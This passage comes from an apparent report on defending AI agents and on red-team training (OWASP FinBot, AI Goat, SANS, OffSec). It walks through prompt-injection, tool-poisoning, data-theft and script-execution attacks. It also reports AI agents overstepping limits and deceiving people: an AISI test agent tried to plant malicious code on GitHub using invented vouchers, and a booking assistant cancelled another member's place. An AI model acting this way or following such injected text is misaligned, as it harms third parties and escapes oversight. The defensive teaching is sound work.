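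Such a tool also makes an inventory misleading, because the list may show one tool when the agent can do everything the account behind that tool can do. ZwillGen reports that features added for convenience, such as inspecting files or installing a helper program, often give an agent similarly broad access once it combines them.

*Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes an agent that reads support tickets and has access to a database. Text hidden in a ticket leads the agent to encrypt every customer email in the database. The attack installs no malicious program, so security software that scans for one has nothing to detect. A tool that could only change the status of the open ticket would have given the attacker almost nothing.

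One of the cases in Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* is a supposedly read-only database that an agent could change. The restriction has to be set in the database account's permissions, so that it applies however the query is worded. Participants in the FinBot workshop encounter both problems in exercises on deleting another vendor's data and running a script.

Narrow tools are useful because a developer can specify in advance what each argument may contain and have code reject everything else. For example, a refund tool can take an order number and an amount, look up the order under the customer's login, and refuse any amount above the price paid.

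Narrow tools also make an agent less useful. Suppose Ana wants to find duplicate photographs, keep the sharpest of each and rename the rest by date. An agent with a shell could write a short script for this, but one with only a deletion tool would have to refuse until a developer built more tools. Every new tool also adds a definition for the model to read and another chance to choose the wrong tool. The losses that Costa and colleagues measured came from rules on data flow, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much less useful narrow tools would make an agent.

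Taking away a coding agent's ability to run commands would probably limit it too much, because running commands is most of its job. The developer can instead restrict the environment it runs in. Snyk recommends an isolated environment that can connect only to approved addresses, with credentials that the system issues for one action and then revokes. The agent can still ruin anything inside that environment, so the developer should keep a copy of the contents elsewhere.

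The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, takes a stricter position. It describes an exploit in which planted text led an agent to run an attacker's commands on the host computer, and concludes that agents aren't fit for safety-critical or national security work because no change to the model can remove the flaw. This is a strong argument against giving an agent an open command line in those settings, but it is less persuasive against an agent whose only tool moves its own user's files to the trash.

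### Misuse with no attacker: AISI's July 2026 runs

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI test took harmful actions on the open internet that nobody had asked for. The test, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, required agents to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

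| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. According to material from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the project's maintainers, one of whom rejected the change. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert.

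The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and didn't break out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. The internet access was broader than its purpose required, since downloading tools doesn't involve opening accounts or writing to strangers. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

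The task also pushed the agents towards unusual methods. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended scope, although some agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the technical report's remark that deceiving people is a recognised part of cyberattack work. An agent told to attack a network could have assumed that deception was allowed.

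The 8% share of affected runs is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do such things, because office assistants don't usually have orders to break into networks and their developers' filters are normally on. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

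The runs show that, even without an attacker, an agent can go well beyond its task and deceive people in the process. AISI couldn't tell at first whether the agents knew their targets were real, so its researchers replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

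In some replays, testers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall. This is further evidence against relying on text to restrain an agent, although telling a model that someone is real isn't the same as forbidding it to contact them.

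The size of the problem varies greatly between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays run by Anthropic, its developer, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started from a chosen point in the original run, after much of the work that led to the attack, so the 83% isn't the chance that a fresh run would lead to the attack.

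AISI has responded mainly with controls outside the model. It is adding finer network restrictions and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI wants to keep the tests realistic, but a network that blocks more will also stop some of the methods a human attacker would use.

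ZwillGen retells a smaller case from the news that is closer to ordinary use. A gym member in Australia asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted dates, then tried the cancellation function on another member's waiting-list place, which moved its user up by one. Nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to cancel anything. The booking system apparently let one member's session cancel another member's place, the same fault as in the weak deletion tool.

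## A three-hour class: the OWASP FinBot workshop

The FinBot workshop gives participants a fictional company in which to cause many of the failures described so far. Oakley and Modalavalasa taught it on 21 April 2026 at the AI Cybersecurity Summit of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. SANS scheduled it for three hours on the summit's second afternoon.

The workshop runs on a public website. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* calls the site a "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after OWASP's deliberately insecure web shop for training. An early version covered only attacks on an agent's goals. By the time the project published *FinBot CTF Is Live*, the challenges also included tool misuse, data theft and code execution. Modalavalasa's *OWASP FinBot CTF* says the aim is to teach risks "beyond prompt injection alone", such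 as broken authorisation.

### The company and its agents

FinBot simulates a company that pays vendors. Vendors register, upload documents and submit invoices, and six AI agents process these submissions. An orchestrator passes each task to one of five specialists, which assess new vendors, approve or reject invoices, check for fraud, make payments and send notifications. Participants also use two separate chat assistants, one for vendors and one for administrators.

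The agents get many of their tools from five MCP servers, and the designers left openings in each:

| Server | What its tools do | Opening for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FinDrive | List, read, upload and delete documents | No check on who owns a file; documents can contain instructions |
| FinStripe | Transfer money and show balances | Tool definitions open to poisoning; no limit on amounts |
| FinMail | Send and read email | Tool definitions open to poisoning; messages can carry data out |
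| SystemUtils | Run scripts and diagnostics, manage storage, send network requests | Accepts any script; requests can carry data out |
| TaxCalc | Calculate taxes | Tax rates that someone can change in the server's settings |

Each participant plays every role. As a vendor, they submit invoices and chat with the vendor assistant. As an administrator, they watch the agents and use the Finance Co-Pilot assistant. They use the attacker's pages to rewrite tool definitions and collect stolen data, and the defender's pages to connect a guardrail. Switching roles is useful because the participant who poisons a tool then sends the innocent request that triggers the attack, and can see how little the administrator would notice.

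Everything runs in the browser on synthetic data, so nobody loses the first half hour to installing software. There are six labs:

| Lab | Goal | Evidence of success | Minutes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting rules | Make the invoice agent reveal how it decides | A judging model gives the leak at least 80 out of 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Policy bypass | Make the agent approve a large invoice from a low-trust vendor | Low trust, more than $10,000 and status "approved", all together | 20 | 100 |
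| Cross-vendor deletion | Delete another vendor's file through the chat | The file's vendor number differs from the session's | 15 | 100 |
| Poisoned email tool | Make a routine request leak vendors' private data | An altered tool definition, and private data in an outgoing email or network request | 25 | 250 |
| Script execution | Make the vendor assistant run a dangerous script | A harmless use of a system tool, then a script with a known dangerous pattern | 20 | 250 |
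| Guardrail | Have a checker reject an invoice approval | A "block" verdict on the call that would approve the invoice | 25 | 150 |

### Attacks through the vendor's own account

In the first lab, participants attack FinBot through the description field on an invoice. FinBot stores the description in a database and later copies it into the invoice agent's prompt, which also contains the company's confidential rules. Participants use the field to get the agent to reveal those rules, including the amount below which it approves invoices automatically and the effect of a vendor's trust level.

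The detector reads only the summary the agent writes when it finishes. A judging model gives 40 to 69 points if the agent mentions a threshold or two while explaining a decision, so reaching 80 requires a systematic leak. Because a model assigns the scores, two similar leaks could fall on opposite sides of 80.

The lab shows the familiar danger of mixing outside text with instructions. It also shows rule designers the benefit of enforcing the approval limit in code, because a vendor who learned the limit would then gain much less.

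The policy bypass lab shows what happens without such code. The company's policy requires a person to review large invoices from low-trust vendors, but it exists only as text in the invoice agent's prompt. The participant registers a vendor that the onboarding agent rates as low-trust, which can take more than one try because that agent tends to be lenient. They then submit an invoice for more than $10,000 with a plain description and see the invoice agent reject it or hold it for review. Finally, they submit another invoice for the same amount with a business reason for paying quickly and see whether the agent approves it.

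Oakley and Modalavalasa's slides present this as the same vendor and amount with different framing, but the participant also moves the due date to the next day, and the agent's rules take due dates into account. Participants may also keep rewriting the description until an invoice gets through, whereas they submit the plain version only once. To measure the effect of the wording, they would have to change nothing else and submit each version several times. A single approval is still enough to prove the main lesson, that no code enforces the limit.

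Deleting another vendor's file requires the least persuasion. The participant registers two or three vendors, uploads files for each and confirms that the web page shows each vendor only its own files. But the chat assistant calls the FinDrive server directly, and that server doesn't check ownership at all. The weak deletion tool in the previous section at least compared two customer numbers. Checking the user's permission inside the tool fixes both.

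Participants first ask the assistant to list files and compare its answer with the web page. If the assistant lists other vendors' files, that is already a leak, and a red team should report it even though the lab awards points only for the deletion.

### One harmless request and three tool calls

In the fourth lab, the participant uses the attacker's pages to edit the definition of FinMail's email tool so that it presents some extra steps as compulsory. The attacker doesn't change the tool's code or talk to an agent. The participant then switches to the administrator's role and asks the Finance Co-Pilot to notify vendors about something routine, such as a change in payment dates over a holiday.

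| Stage | What happens | Where the private data is |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Co-Pilot receives the administrator's message along with the poisoned definition | In the company's records |
| Record lookup | The Co-Pilot fetches the vendor's details, including tax and bank account numbers | In the text the model reads |
| Email | The Co-Pilot puts the details in the notification and adds the attacker as a hidden recipient | In the vendor's and the attacker's mailboxes |
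| Network request | The Co-Pilot posts the details to an outside address | On the attacker's server as well |

The lookup might not seem odd in a log, since an agent could need a vendor's record to find its email address. The private details in the message are harder to explain, and a holiday notice never requires a network request. Removing the network request tool from the Co-Pilot would block one way of sending data out, but the attacker would still receive the email.

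The detector requires both an altered definition and private data in the email or network request. An altered definition alone shows only that someone edited the text. The agent may have ignored it, as agents usually ignored instructions in tool descriptions in the MCP Security Bench experiments. Private data alone isn't enough because the detector counts email addresses as private data, so an ordinary notice with a contact address might qualify. A participant could also directly ask the Co-Pilot to send out a bank account number, which would be a different attack.

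The two conditions still don't prove that the poisoning caused the leak, because the detector checks them separately. Under the published criteria, someone could change one word of the definition, openly ask for the bank details and pass. A better test would be to restore the original definition, repeat the administrator's request and confirm that the leak stops. The poisoned-tool lab has no such baseline, although the policy bypass lab does.

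Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a similar real case, a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that stole data. A stored hash of the definition would catch the FinBot attack, in which participants change the definition, but it would miss this one because the publisher changed the code.

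Help Net Security also explains Meta's rule of thumb that an agent working without human approval should have no more than two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The Co-Pilot has all three, so under this rule a person would have to approve its emails.

### A vendor's assistant that can run scripts

The fifth lab starts with a configuration mistake. Someone connected the vendor assistant to SystemUtils, although vendors have no reason to run scripts on the company's server. The participant tries to make the assistant run a dangerous script.

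The detector doesn't count the script unless the assistant has already used a system tool for something harmless. Oakley and Modalavalasa say that a model becomes less likely to refuse after complying with safe requests. This is plausible, and the STAC tests support it, but the FinBot lab can't confirm it, because a direct request earns no points even if it works. Participants could leave thinking the build-up was necessary when it wasn't.

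In an optional version, the participant acts as a vendor and uploads a document containing instructions that a human reader can't see. The harm occurs later, when an administrator asks the Co-Pilot to review the vendor's documents. One document can affect every administrator who has the Co-Pilot review it.

Both versions show that these assistants should never have had a tool for running scripts. Training the model to refuse more often would help, but disconnecting SystemUtils from the vendor assistant would end the direct attack.

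### How the exercises teach

FinBot detects successful attacks automatically and in real time (SC Media, 2026). Unlike a traditional capture the flag, it has no hidden text for participants to find and submit as proof. Automatic detection suits agents because many attacks on them leave a result that a program can check, such as a missing file or a changed invoice. A participant can't earn points for the deletion lab if the assistant only claims to have deleted something.

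Each challenge has a series of hints, which deduct between 10 and 75 points from the score when used. A beginner who gets stuck can therefore use hints to keep up with the class. But the final score then reflects willingness to use hints as well as skill, so it is a poor measure of what someone can do alone.

The policy bypass lab also halves the points for crude prompt injection, which orders the agent to ignore its rules. Without this penalty, many participants would probably use that method throughout and miss the more useful lesson that an agent can also break its policy when given a reason that sounds like normal business. A filter looking for suspicious commands would probably let such a request through.

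In a real assessment, if a crude command works, the red team should report it as urgent, because anyone could use it. Oakley and Modalavalasa's scoring makes sense for a class, but someone who learned to treat crude attacks as second-rate would test a live system badly.

Another stated aim of the workshop is to teach participants to find attacks in event logs. Participants can watch a stream of activity while they work, but none of the six labs gives points for finding an attack in a log. A FinBot talk announced in Sessionize's *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action* gives traces more attention, demonstrating how three kinds of attack appear in them and which signals are reliable.

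### The guardrail lab

The last lab uses a before-tool hook, a point in the program where FinBot sends the details of a tool call to an outside checker just before the call runs. For an invoice approval, a shortened version of the message might look like this:

```json
{
  "hook_kind": "before_tool",
  "session_id": "sess_204",
  "workflow_id": "wf_31",
  "tool_name": "update_invoice_status",
  "tool_arguments": {
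    "invoice_id": 1042,
    "status": "approved"
  }
}
```

The checker answers with a verdict, either "allow" or "block", and may add a reason:

```json
{
  "verdict": "block",
  "reason": "This approval needs a person"
}
```

The instructors provide the checker. Participants paste in its web address, turn on the hook, send a test message and then submit an invoice that the agent will approve. The lab is complete when the checker returns "block" for the approval. This teaches where a guardrail belongs and what information it gets, but it gives little practice in writing rules, although the workshop lists configuring policies and rules among its aims.

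The designers' claim that every attack ends in a tool call is true of the approval, the deletion, the leak and the script, but it fits the first lab poorly because the harm there is confidential text in the agent's summary. FinBot also has hooks that run before the model gets its input, after it replies and after a tool returns a result. A checker that ran after the model's reply would be more likely to catch leaked rules.

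#### The tool runs anyway

The slides describe the invoice approval as "prevented", but the lab guide explains that the guardrail is passive. FinBot records the guardrail's verdict but runs the tool anyway, so the agent still approves the invoice.

Participants therefore never see how an agent reacts when a program blocks its call. The agent might report the problem, try again or, like the consumer assistant in ZwillGen's account, look for another route. A developer needs to know how the agent will react before relying on a block.

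A company could use passive checking to test a new rule for a week and count how much legitimate work it would have stopped before enforcing it. The FinBot lab doesn't include this counting step.

#### Blocking legitimate invoices

The checker only has to block an approval, whether or not the invoice is fraudulent. The instructions even suggest submitting a small invoice that the agent approves automatically, so a participant can complete the defence lab by blocking a payment that the company wants to make.

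A narrower rule would look up the invoice and enforce the policy from the second lab:

```python
def verdict(tool_name, arguments):
    if tool_name != "update_invoice_status":
        return "allow"
    if arguments["status"] != "approved":
        return "allow"
    invoice = invoices.get(arguments["invoice_id"])
    vendor = vendors.get(invoice.vendor_id)
    if vendor.trust_level == "low" and invoice.amount > 10000:
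        return "block"
    return "allow"
```

| Invoice | Blocking every approval | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| $400 from a vendor with standard trust | Blocked | Allowed |
| $25,000 from a low-trust vendor, with a persuasive story | Blocked | Blocked |
| $27,000 from a low-trust vendor, split into three invoices of $9,000 | Blocked | Allowed |
| $25,000 from a dishonest vendor that talked its way to standard trust | Blocked | Allowed |

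Blocking everything looks best if the only test is whether attacks get through. The first row shows its drawback, which FinBot doesn't score. The last row shows a weakness in the narrower rule, which relies on a trust level that another agent assigned and a vendor may have influenced.

Another OWASP project did test its guardrail on harmless material. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports that this guard, which protects an agent's stored memory, caught 37 of 40 attacks and wrongly flagged none of 15 harmless samples. With only 15 samples, a guard that wrongly flagged one harmless item in ten would have a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of flagging none of them. A similar test would still be easy to add to the FinBot lab, with ten ordinary invoices and a score that falls for each one blocked.

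#### One call at a time

The split invoice gets through because the narrower rule checks each approval separately. The chained calls in the AgentLAB experiment exploit the same weakness. Each FinBot message also carries a session number and a workflow number, which the exercise doesn't use. With these, a checker could add up a vendor's recent invoices, or record when an agent reads private data and check what it sends afterwards.

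The bonus exercise, Carte Noire, instead involves blocking outgoing tool calls that contain private data. It is the defensive counterpart of the poisoned-tool lab and is worth 250 points, compared with 150 for the basic guardrail. The checker has to inspect each call's contents so that it can allow an email with a holiday notice but block one with a bank account number. It can catch that leak without any record of the earlier lookup, because the private data is visible in the email.

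Oakley and Modalavalasa write in their slides that such a guardrail would have stopped the theft entirely. That would be true only if the program obeyed the verdict and the checker recognised the data. Two of Agent Memory Guard's three misses were access keys slightly too long to match its patterns. Its creator, Vaishnavi Gudur, told Help Net Security that an attacker could also hide sensitive data by encoding it or splitting it up. A checker that looked for private data without comparing it with the recipient would also block an email from the company confirming a vendor's own bank details to that vendor.

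Carte Noire is a better exercise than the basic lab because the checker has to separate harmful calls from harmless ones. But it is optional and is scheduled for the wrap-up or after the workshop.

### Why attack gets most of the time

The five attack labs take 95 minutes and the guardrail lab takes 25, so the attack labs account for 79% of the lab time. They also account for 800 of the 950 points. The schedule has two 90-minute sessions and a 15-minute break, 15 minutes more than the slot in the SANS agenda. The first session includes a 15-minute buffer, but if the labs overran, the guardrail lab would be the most likely to lose time because it comes last.

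The designers ordered the labs so that each prepares participants for the next. The rules from the first lab help with the policy bypass, and participants learn from the attacks what a guardrail has to catch. This is a good reason to begin with an attack, because someone who has made an agent misbehave in several ways will understand why it helps to check the tool call, whatever caused it.

It is a weaker reason for leaving nearly all the defensive work until the end. After each attack, the lab guide explains a remedy, such as checking ownership in the tool or removing tools the agent doesn't need, but participants don't apply it. Adding an ownership check to FinDrive or disconnecting SystemUtils would each end an attack outright, and neither fix depends on detecting suspicious behaviour. With ten minutes after the deletion lab, participants could switch on the ownership check, try the attack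 again and confirm that they can still delete their own files.

Some older research supports giving defence more time. *Software-testing education* (2020), a review of teaching methods, quotes a finding that students who learned to write good defensive programs could also write effective attacks, while the reverse wasn't true. In *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021), a study of training for software developers, participants rated defensive and mixed exercises highly and modestly preferred the defensive ones. Neither study involved AI agents, and ratings measure what participants thought of an exercise, so this is weak evidence about FinBot. It is also more relevant to how much defence to teach than to when to teach it.

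*Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails* (Van hamme, 2025) describes a class that reversed the order. Security professionals first built guardrails to protect secrets in an AI application, then attacked one another's. Within 40 minutes they had extracted every secret. In this format, participants see their own defence fail, which they can't do with FinBot's ready-made checker. It probably also requires more technical skill, since everyone has to build guardrails first.

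There seem to be no published results on what participants in the FinBot workshop learned. On its summit page, SANS thanks attendees but gives no scores or survey answers for the workshop. The certificates aren't evidence of learning either, because participants could request one during the break, before the second half, by giving a name, an email address and, optionally, an employer.

Google published survey results from an AI-themed capture the flag at the DEF CON hacker conference, where 77% of respondents found its experimental security assistant very or extremely helpful in solving the challenges. That figure measures satisfaction with a tool, and a similar survey for FinBot would provide little evidence of what students learned.

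FinBot's records could show how many people finished each lab and how many hints they used. The instructors could test whether the class changes how people work by giving participants an unfamiliar agent's tool list before the workshop and another agent's list some weeks later. Each time, participants would say which permissions they would remove, which calls they would check and which legitimate tasks those changes would interrupt.

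## Longer courses, practice labs and examinations

Participants in a three-hour class have little time to repair what they break. By autumn 2026, practitioners who wanted more could choose among several larger options.

AI Goat is a free program that simulates an online shop with deliberate security flaws. AI Security Consortium's *Announcing AI Goat v2.0* (2026) describes 46 exercises, up from 17 in the previous version. In June, the training company OffSec (2026) announced AI-300, a course with a certificate for people who pass its exam. SANS's *SEC536* is a three-day class on attacking AI systems. Lagonsin's *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (2026) reports that SpecterOps, a security company that maps attack routes through corporate networks, made an eight-hour course with OpenAI.

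Nearly all the available details come from the organisations that offer the training, so they are good evidence of what it contains but poor evidence that it works.

| Offering | Where learners practise | Defensive work | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Goat v2.0 | A vulnerable shop, on their own computer or in Google's Colab service | Three levels of defence, built from 19 controls | Capture-the-flag challenges |
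| OffSec AI-300 | Labs that imitate company systems, including several agents working together | All five announced skills are attacks | 24-hour practical exam |
| SANS SEC536 | 15 labs in a virtual machine that learners keep | Explained alongside each attack | Certification from GIAC, a separate step |
| SpecterOps and OpenAI | Labs, with access to OpenAI's models and its coding agent, Codex | One of three main areas | Lagonsin mentions none |

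The defence column includes both using AI for defensive work and defending AI agents, which are different skills. The defensive part of the SpecterOps course is about using AI to plan for threats, test systems and take apart unknown programs. Learning to analyse malicious software with a model doesn't teach someone how to stop a model from emailing out customer records. Schroeder (2026) says in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence* that the course also teaches people to defend agents.

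SANS links each technique to the design decision, control or log entry that would have stopped it. But all 15 lab titles are about attacks or weaknesses, so learners probably practise the attack and then read about the fix, much as they do in FinBot.

### From a false review to a hijacked agent

The earlier version of AI Goat had a single target, a shopping chatbot called Cracky. According to AI Security Consortium's *AIGoat*, learners could put false claims in product reviews and watch the chatbot repeat them as fact. In another exercise, they persuaded it to confirm refunds it had no authority to give. That version had no agent that could call tools, so the harm came mostly from what the chatbot wrote.

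Version 2.0 adds an agent with tools and a memory, and connects to four MCP servers. Its final exercise is "Agentic Kill Chain: The Compromised eCommerce Agent". A kill chain is the series of stages in an attack, from the first look at a target to the final damage. This exercise also starts with a poisoned product review, but ends with the attacker in control of the agent.

A review is a realistic way in because a shop wants strangers to write reviews and a shopping agent has good reason to read them. To see what a learner might look for, suppose a shopper asks an agent which of two kettles to buy. An invented version of the attack could go like this:

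| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Someone posts a kettle review that contains an instruction for the agent | A check on new reviews before the shop publishes them |
| Reading | The agent fetches the reviews to compare the kettles | Giving the agent only the star ratings |
| Taking data | The agent looks up the shopper's past orders, as the review told it to | Switching off order lookups once the agent has read a review |
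| Sending data | The agent puts the orders in a public product question | A rule that private data can't go into public posts |
| Lasting control | The agent saves the instruction in its memory | A rule that text from reviews can't be written to memory |

The shopper may see only a sensible recommendation.

In AI Goat's exercise, learners run the attack in "vulnerable" mode and then replay it in "defended" and "guardrailed" modes. The earlier version had three similar levels for its chatbot. The lowest had no protection. The middle one added a stricter prompt, checks on the user's message, a classifier for suspicious requests and a filter on replies. The highest used NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for writing rules that limit a model's inputs and outputs.

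Those checks applied to the shopper's message and the chatbot's reply, which could both be harmless in the kettle attack. Version 2.0 is better for teaching tool abuse because it extends the three levels to the agent, its document search and its MCP connections.

### Changing the defence and nothing else

If the review and the shopper's question stay the same, a learner can attribute a different result to the defence. FinBot's policy bypass lab doesn't offer such a clean comparison. Replaying the same attack also shows at which step a defence takes effect. For example, the agent might still follow the instructions in the review and look up the orders, but fail to post them.

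A single replay isn't enough to show that a control works, though. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time in vulnerable mode, it will still fail 40% of the time with a useless control, and a learner who tries only once could think the control had stopped it. Five failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

Each mode can also add several controls at once, so when an attack fails in defended mode, the learner can't tell which of them helped. A two-day class built on AI Goat addresses this problem. In DEF CON's outline, *Attacking & Defending AI Systems, MCP, RAG, AI Agents through AIGoat*, learners attack a recruiting assistant through a planted résumé and a poisoned tool description. The assistant first ranks candidates wrongly. Long after the attacker has gone, an instruction left in its memory takes effect when a scheduled job runs, and reaches the candidate database.

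Learners then repeat the attack with one control switched on at a time to find out which controls stop it, which only slow it down, and which look protective but have no effect. Identifying the last kind is the most valuable, because a company may be paying for such controls.

Even this method can mislead. Suppose an agent can leak data by email or by a web request, and uses whichever is available. Blocking only one of them won't stop the leak, so a learner who tests each control alone might discard both, even though together they would stop it. Learners should therefore also start with every control on and remove one at a time. They can't test every combination, since 19 controls that could each be on or off would give more than 500,000.

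A fixed attack can also make a defence look better than it is. A filter that recognised the exact words of the kettle review would get a perfect score, but an attacker could get past it by rephrasing. In AgentLAB, the attacking model rewrote its requests whenever it got stuck, which is closer to what a determined person would do. The DEF CON outline covers this problem with the question of whether a defence stops an attack or only moves it elsewhere. A good exercise would replay the attack unchanged to identify the effect of the defence, and then let the learner adapt the attack. It would also run the plain kettle question in every mode to check that the agent still reads reviews.

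### Which kinds of tool abuse the courses name

The published descriptions differ greatly in length. SANS lists individual techniques for each part of its class. OffSec's announcement lists five broad skills and refers readers to its course page for the details. The description of the SpecterOps course here comes mainly from a news report. In the table, "not named" for the OffSec and SpecterOps courses means that the announcement or news report doesn't mention the topic, but the course may still teach it.

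| Kind of tool abuse | AI Goat and its two-day class | OffSec AI-300 | SANS SEC536 | SpecterOps and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered definitions and results | Tool poisoning, false tool descriptions, server impersonation | Not named | Tool poisoning and rug pulls | Prompt injection, but not altered definitions |
| Chained calls | Cross-tool attacks | Not named, though attacks on multi-agent workflows might include it | Not named, but a related warning sign is | Not named |
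| Excessive permissions | Excessive agency and excessive tool permissions | Not named | The harm an agent's full set of abilities allows after one injection | Not named |
| Misuse without an attacker | Rogue agents and cascading failures, taught among the attacks | Not named | Failures in which a model pursues the wrong goal | Not named |

All of them teach some form of prompt injection or attack on agents, but lessons on chaining are harder to find, partly because the word has several meanings. SANS uses it to mean linking injections through documents, emails and web pages. The kill chain in AI Goat is a series of stages in an attack. Neither is necessarily a chain of permitted calls like the one in the shop example.

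SANS comes close with the "lethal trifecta", a common name for combining all three elements of Meta's rule of thumb (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). A learner who understands it will look at combinations of tools, but the idea wouldn't help against a chain that only destroys data, like the one that deleted the patent application.

The two-day class comes closer with what DEF CON calls composite chains, on platforms where several customers share one system. These attacks pass through shared memory or from one agent to another, even though every barrier holds when tested separately. A company that tests each barrier separately would find no fault in a system that leaks. Checking each tool call separately has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

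Misuse without an attacker gets even less attention. SANS covers specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues a goal learned in training in a new situation where doing so causes harm. Either could explain why an agent misbehaves on an ordinary task, but SANS presents them as behaviours for a tester to exploit, and one of the labs is called "Weaponizing a Sycophantic AI".

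An exercise on accidents would need a different design. The instructor could use ZwillGen's obstacle test on a routine task with no hostile text and have learners find the point where the agent should have stopped. This would be harder to turn into a contest because there would be no payload to discover, but developers will encounter this kind of failure even if nobody attacks them.

### What an exam result tells an employer

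OffSec describes its exam as a 24-hour practical red team engagement. Passing it shows that a candidate can assess and exploit AI systems, which is better evidence of skill than reciting memorised definitions. It is weaker evidence that the candidate can defend those systems, because someone who can make an agent leak records may still propose an inadequate fix, such as adding a line to the system prompt.

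The exam objectives for GIAC's AI Penetration Tester certification include direct and indirect injection, attacks on infrastructure, alignment problems and complex AI architectures. SANS matches its class to these objectives, but only two of the class's 15 labs have agents or MCP in their titles. Others deal with stealing models, fooling image recognition and flaws in web interfaces. An employer who needs someone to test an accounts agent should therefore ask certificate holders directly about tool permissions.

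AI Goat's challenges have a different weakness, which is that the project publishes complete solutions. AI Security Consortium's *AI Goat* explains that the program creates a different flag (a code that proves success) for each user, so learners can't share answers. But someone who follows the published solutions will still get a genuine flag without having worked anything out. The two-day class ends with eight to ten timed challenges and no walkthroughs, which should be a better test.

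None of these results can show that a course taught the skill. OffSec aims AI-300 at experienced testers, and many of them might have done well without it. AI Security Consortium quotes a past student who found its workshop practical and thorough, but one student's opinion doesn't measure learning. The older teaching studies mentioned in connection with FinBot also don't show whether replaying an attack helps.

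An instructor could test that last point with AI Goat. Half the class, chosen at random, would attack the shopping agent and read an explanation of the defences. The other half would spend the same total time attacking it and replaying the attack with different controls. Both groups would then choose two controls for an unfamiliar agent. The instructor would count how many attacks those controls stopped and how many ordinary tasks they broke. If the groups did equally well, the replays would be extra work to teach something that people can learn by reading.

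### The argument over publishing working attacks

SANS argues that accurately imitating real attacks gives an organisation "an honest measure of its real risk exposure". AI Security Consortium says people can't learn these skills by reading and need a target to practise on. Anyone who builds such exercises has to decide how much of each attack to make public.

Their argument is stronger for agents than for much other software. Whether an attack works depends on the model, the system prompt and the tools, so a company can't learn from a written warning whether its own agent is vulnerable. A developer also needs a working attack to confirm that a fix is effective.

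The counterargument is that criminals benefit from practice too. AI Goat includes a real defensive product, NeMo Guardrails, and the challenge worth the most points in the earlier version was called "Guardrail Erosion". A criminal could rehearse on a laptop, where no company would see the failed tool calls that David C advises watching for. SANS also teaches people to identify and bypass commercial guardrails.

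A recent crime shows how useful free tools can be to attackers. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that one person used Cairn, an open-source program for directing AI agents, against more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into over 100 of them in less than a month. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated the cost at about $50 per successful break-in.

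This is only indirect evidence about teaching, because Cairn is a general problem-solving program, not a course, and the agents exploited weaknesses in ordinary websites. The attacker's instructions were usually shorter than 100 Chinese characters, which suggests that the agents supplied much of the expertise. If so, withholding a lesson might not have slowed this attacker much. A small amount of published know-how could also enable more attacks than it used to, because an agent can apply it to a thousand targets.

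#### Safeguards and their limits

The most common safeguard is to isolate the target. The AI Security Consortium tells users to run AI Goat only on their own machine and never to expose it to the internet. In version 2.0, other computers on a lab's network can reach the Docker edition, which runs in containers. This is convenient for a class, but the instructor has to make sure the network is closed.

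A lab can also be only partly isolated. A course from Antisyphon Training runs its containers and MCP server on the student's laptop but sends text to outside companies' models. This does little harm with made-up data, but a student who used real customer records would be sending them to an outside company.

Synthetic data protects people if an exercise goes wrong. AI Goat has a fictional shop and sample accounts, so a successful theft yields nothing of value. Using synthetic data doesn't prevent someone from applying the same skill elsewhere.

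Participation terms do even less to stop a determined criminal. *MCPGoat*, a deliberately vulnerable MCP server with 26 challenges, carries the notice "Authorized training use only". This makes the rule clear to honest learners and may help an employer discipline someone who breaks it. AI Goat's licence forbids commercial use of its lessons without permission, which protects the project's income more than the public. DEF CON limits the November class to government bodies and participants from the Gulf states, but anyone can download the platform.

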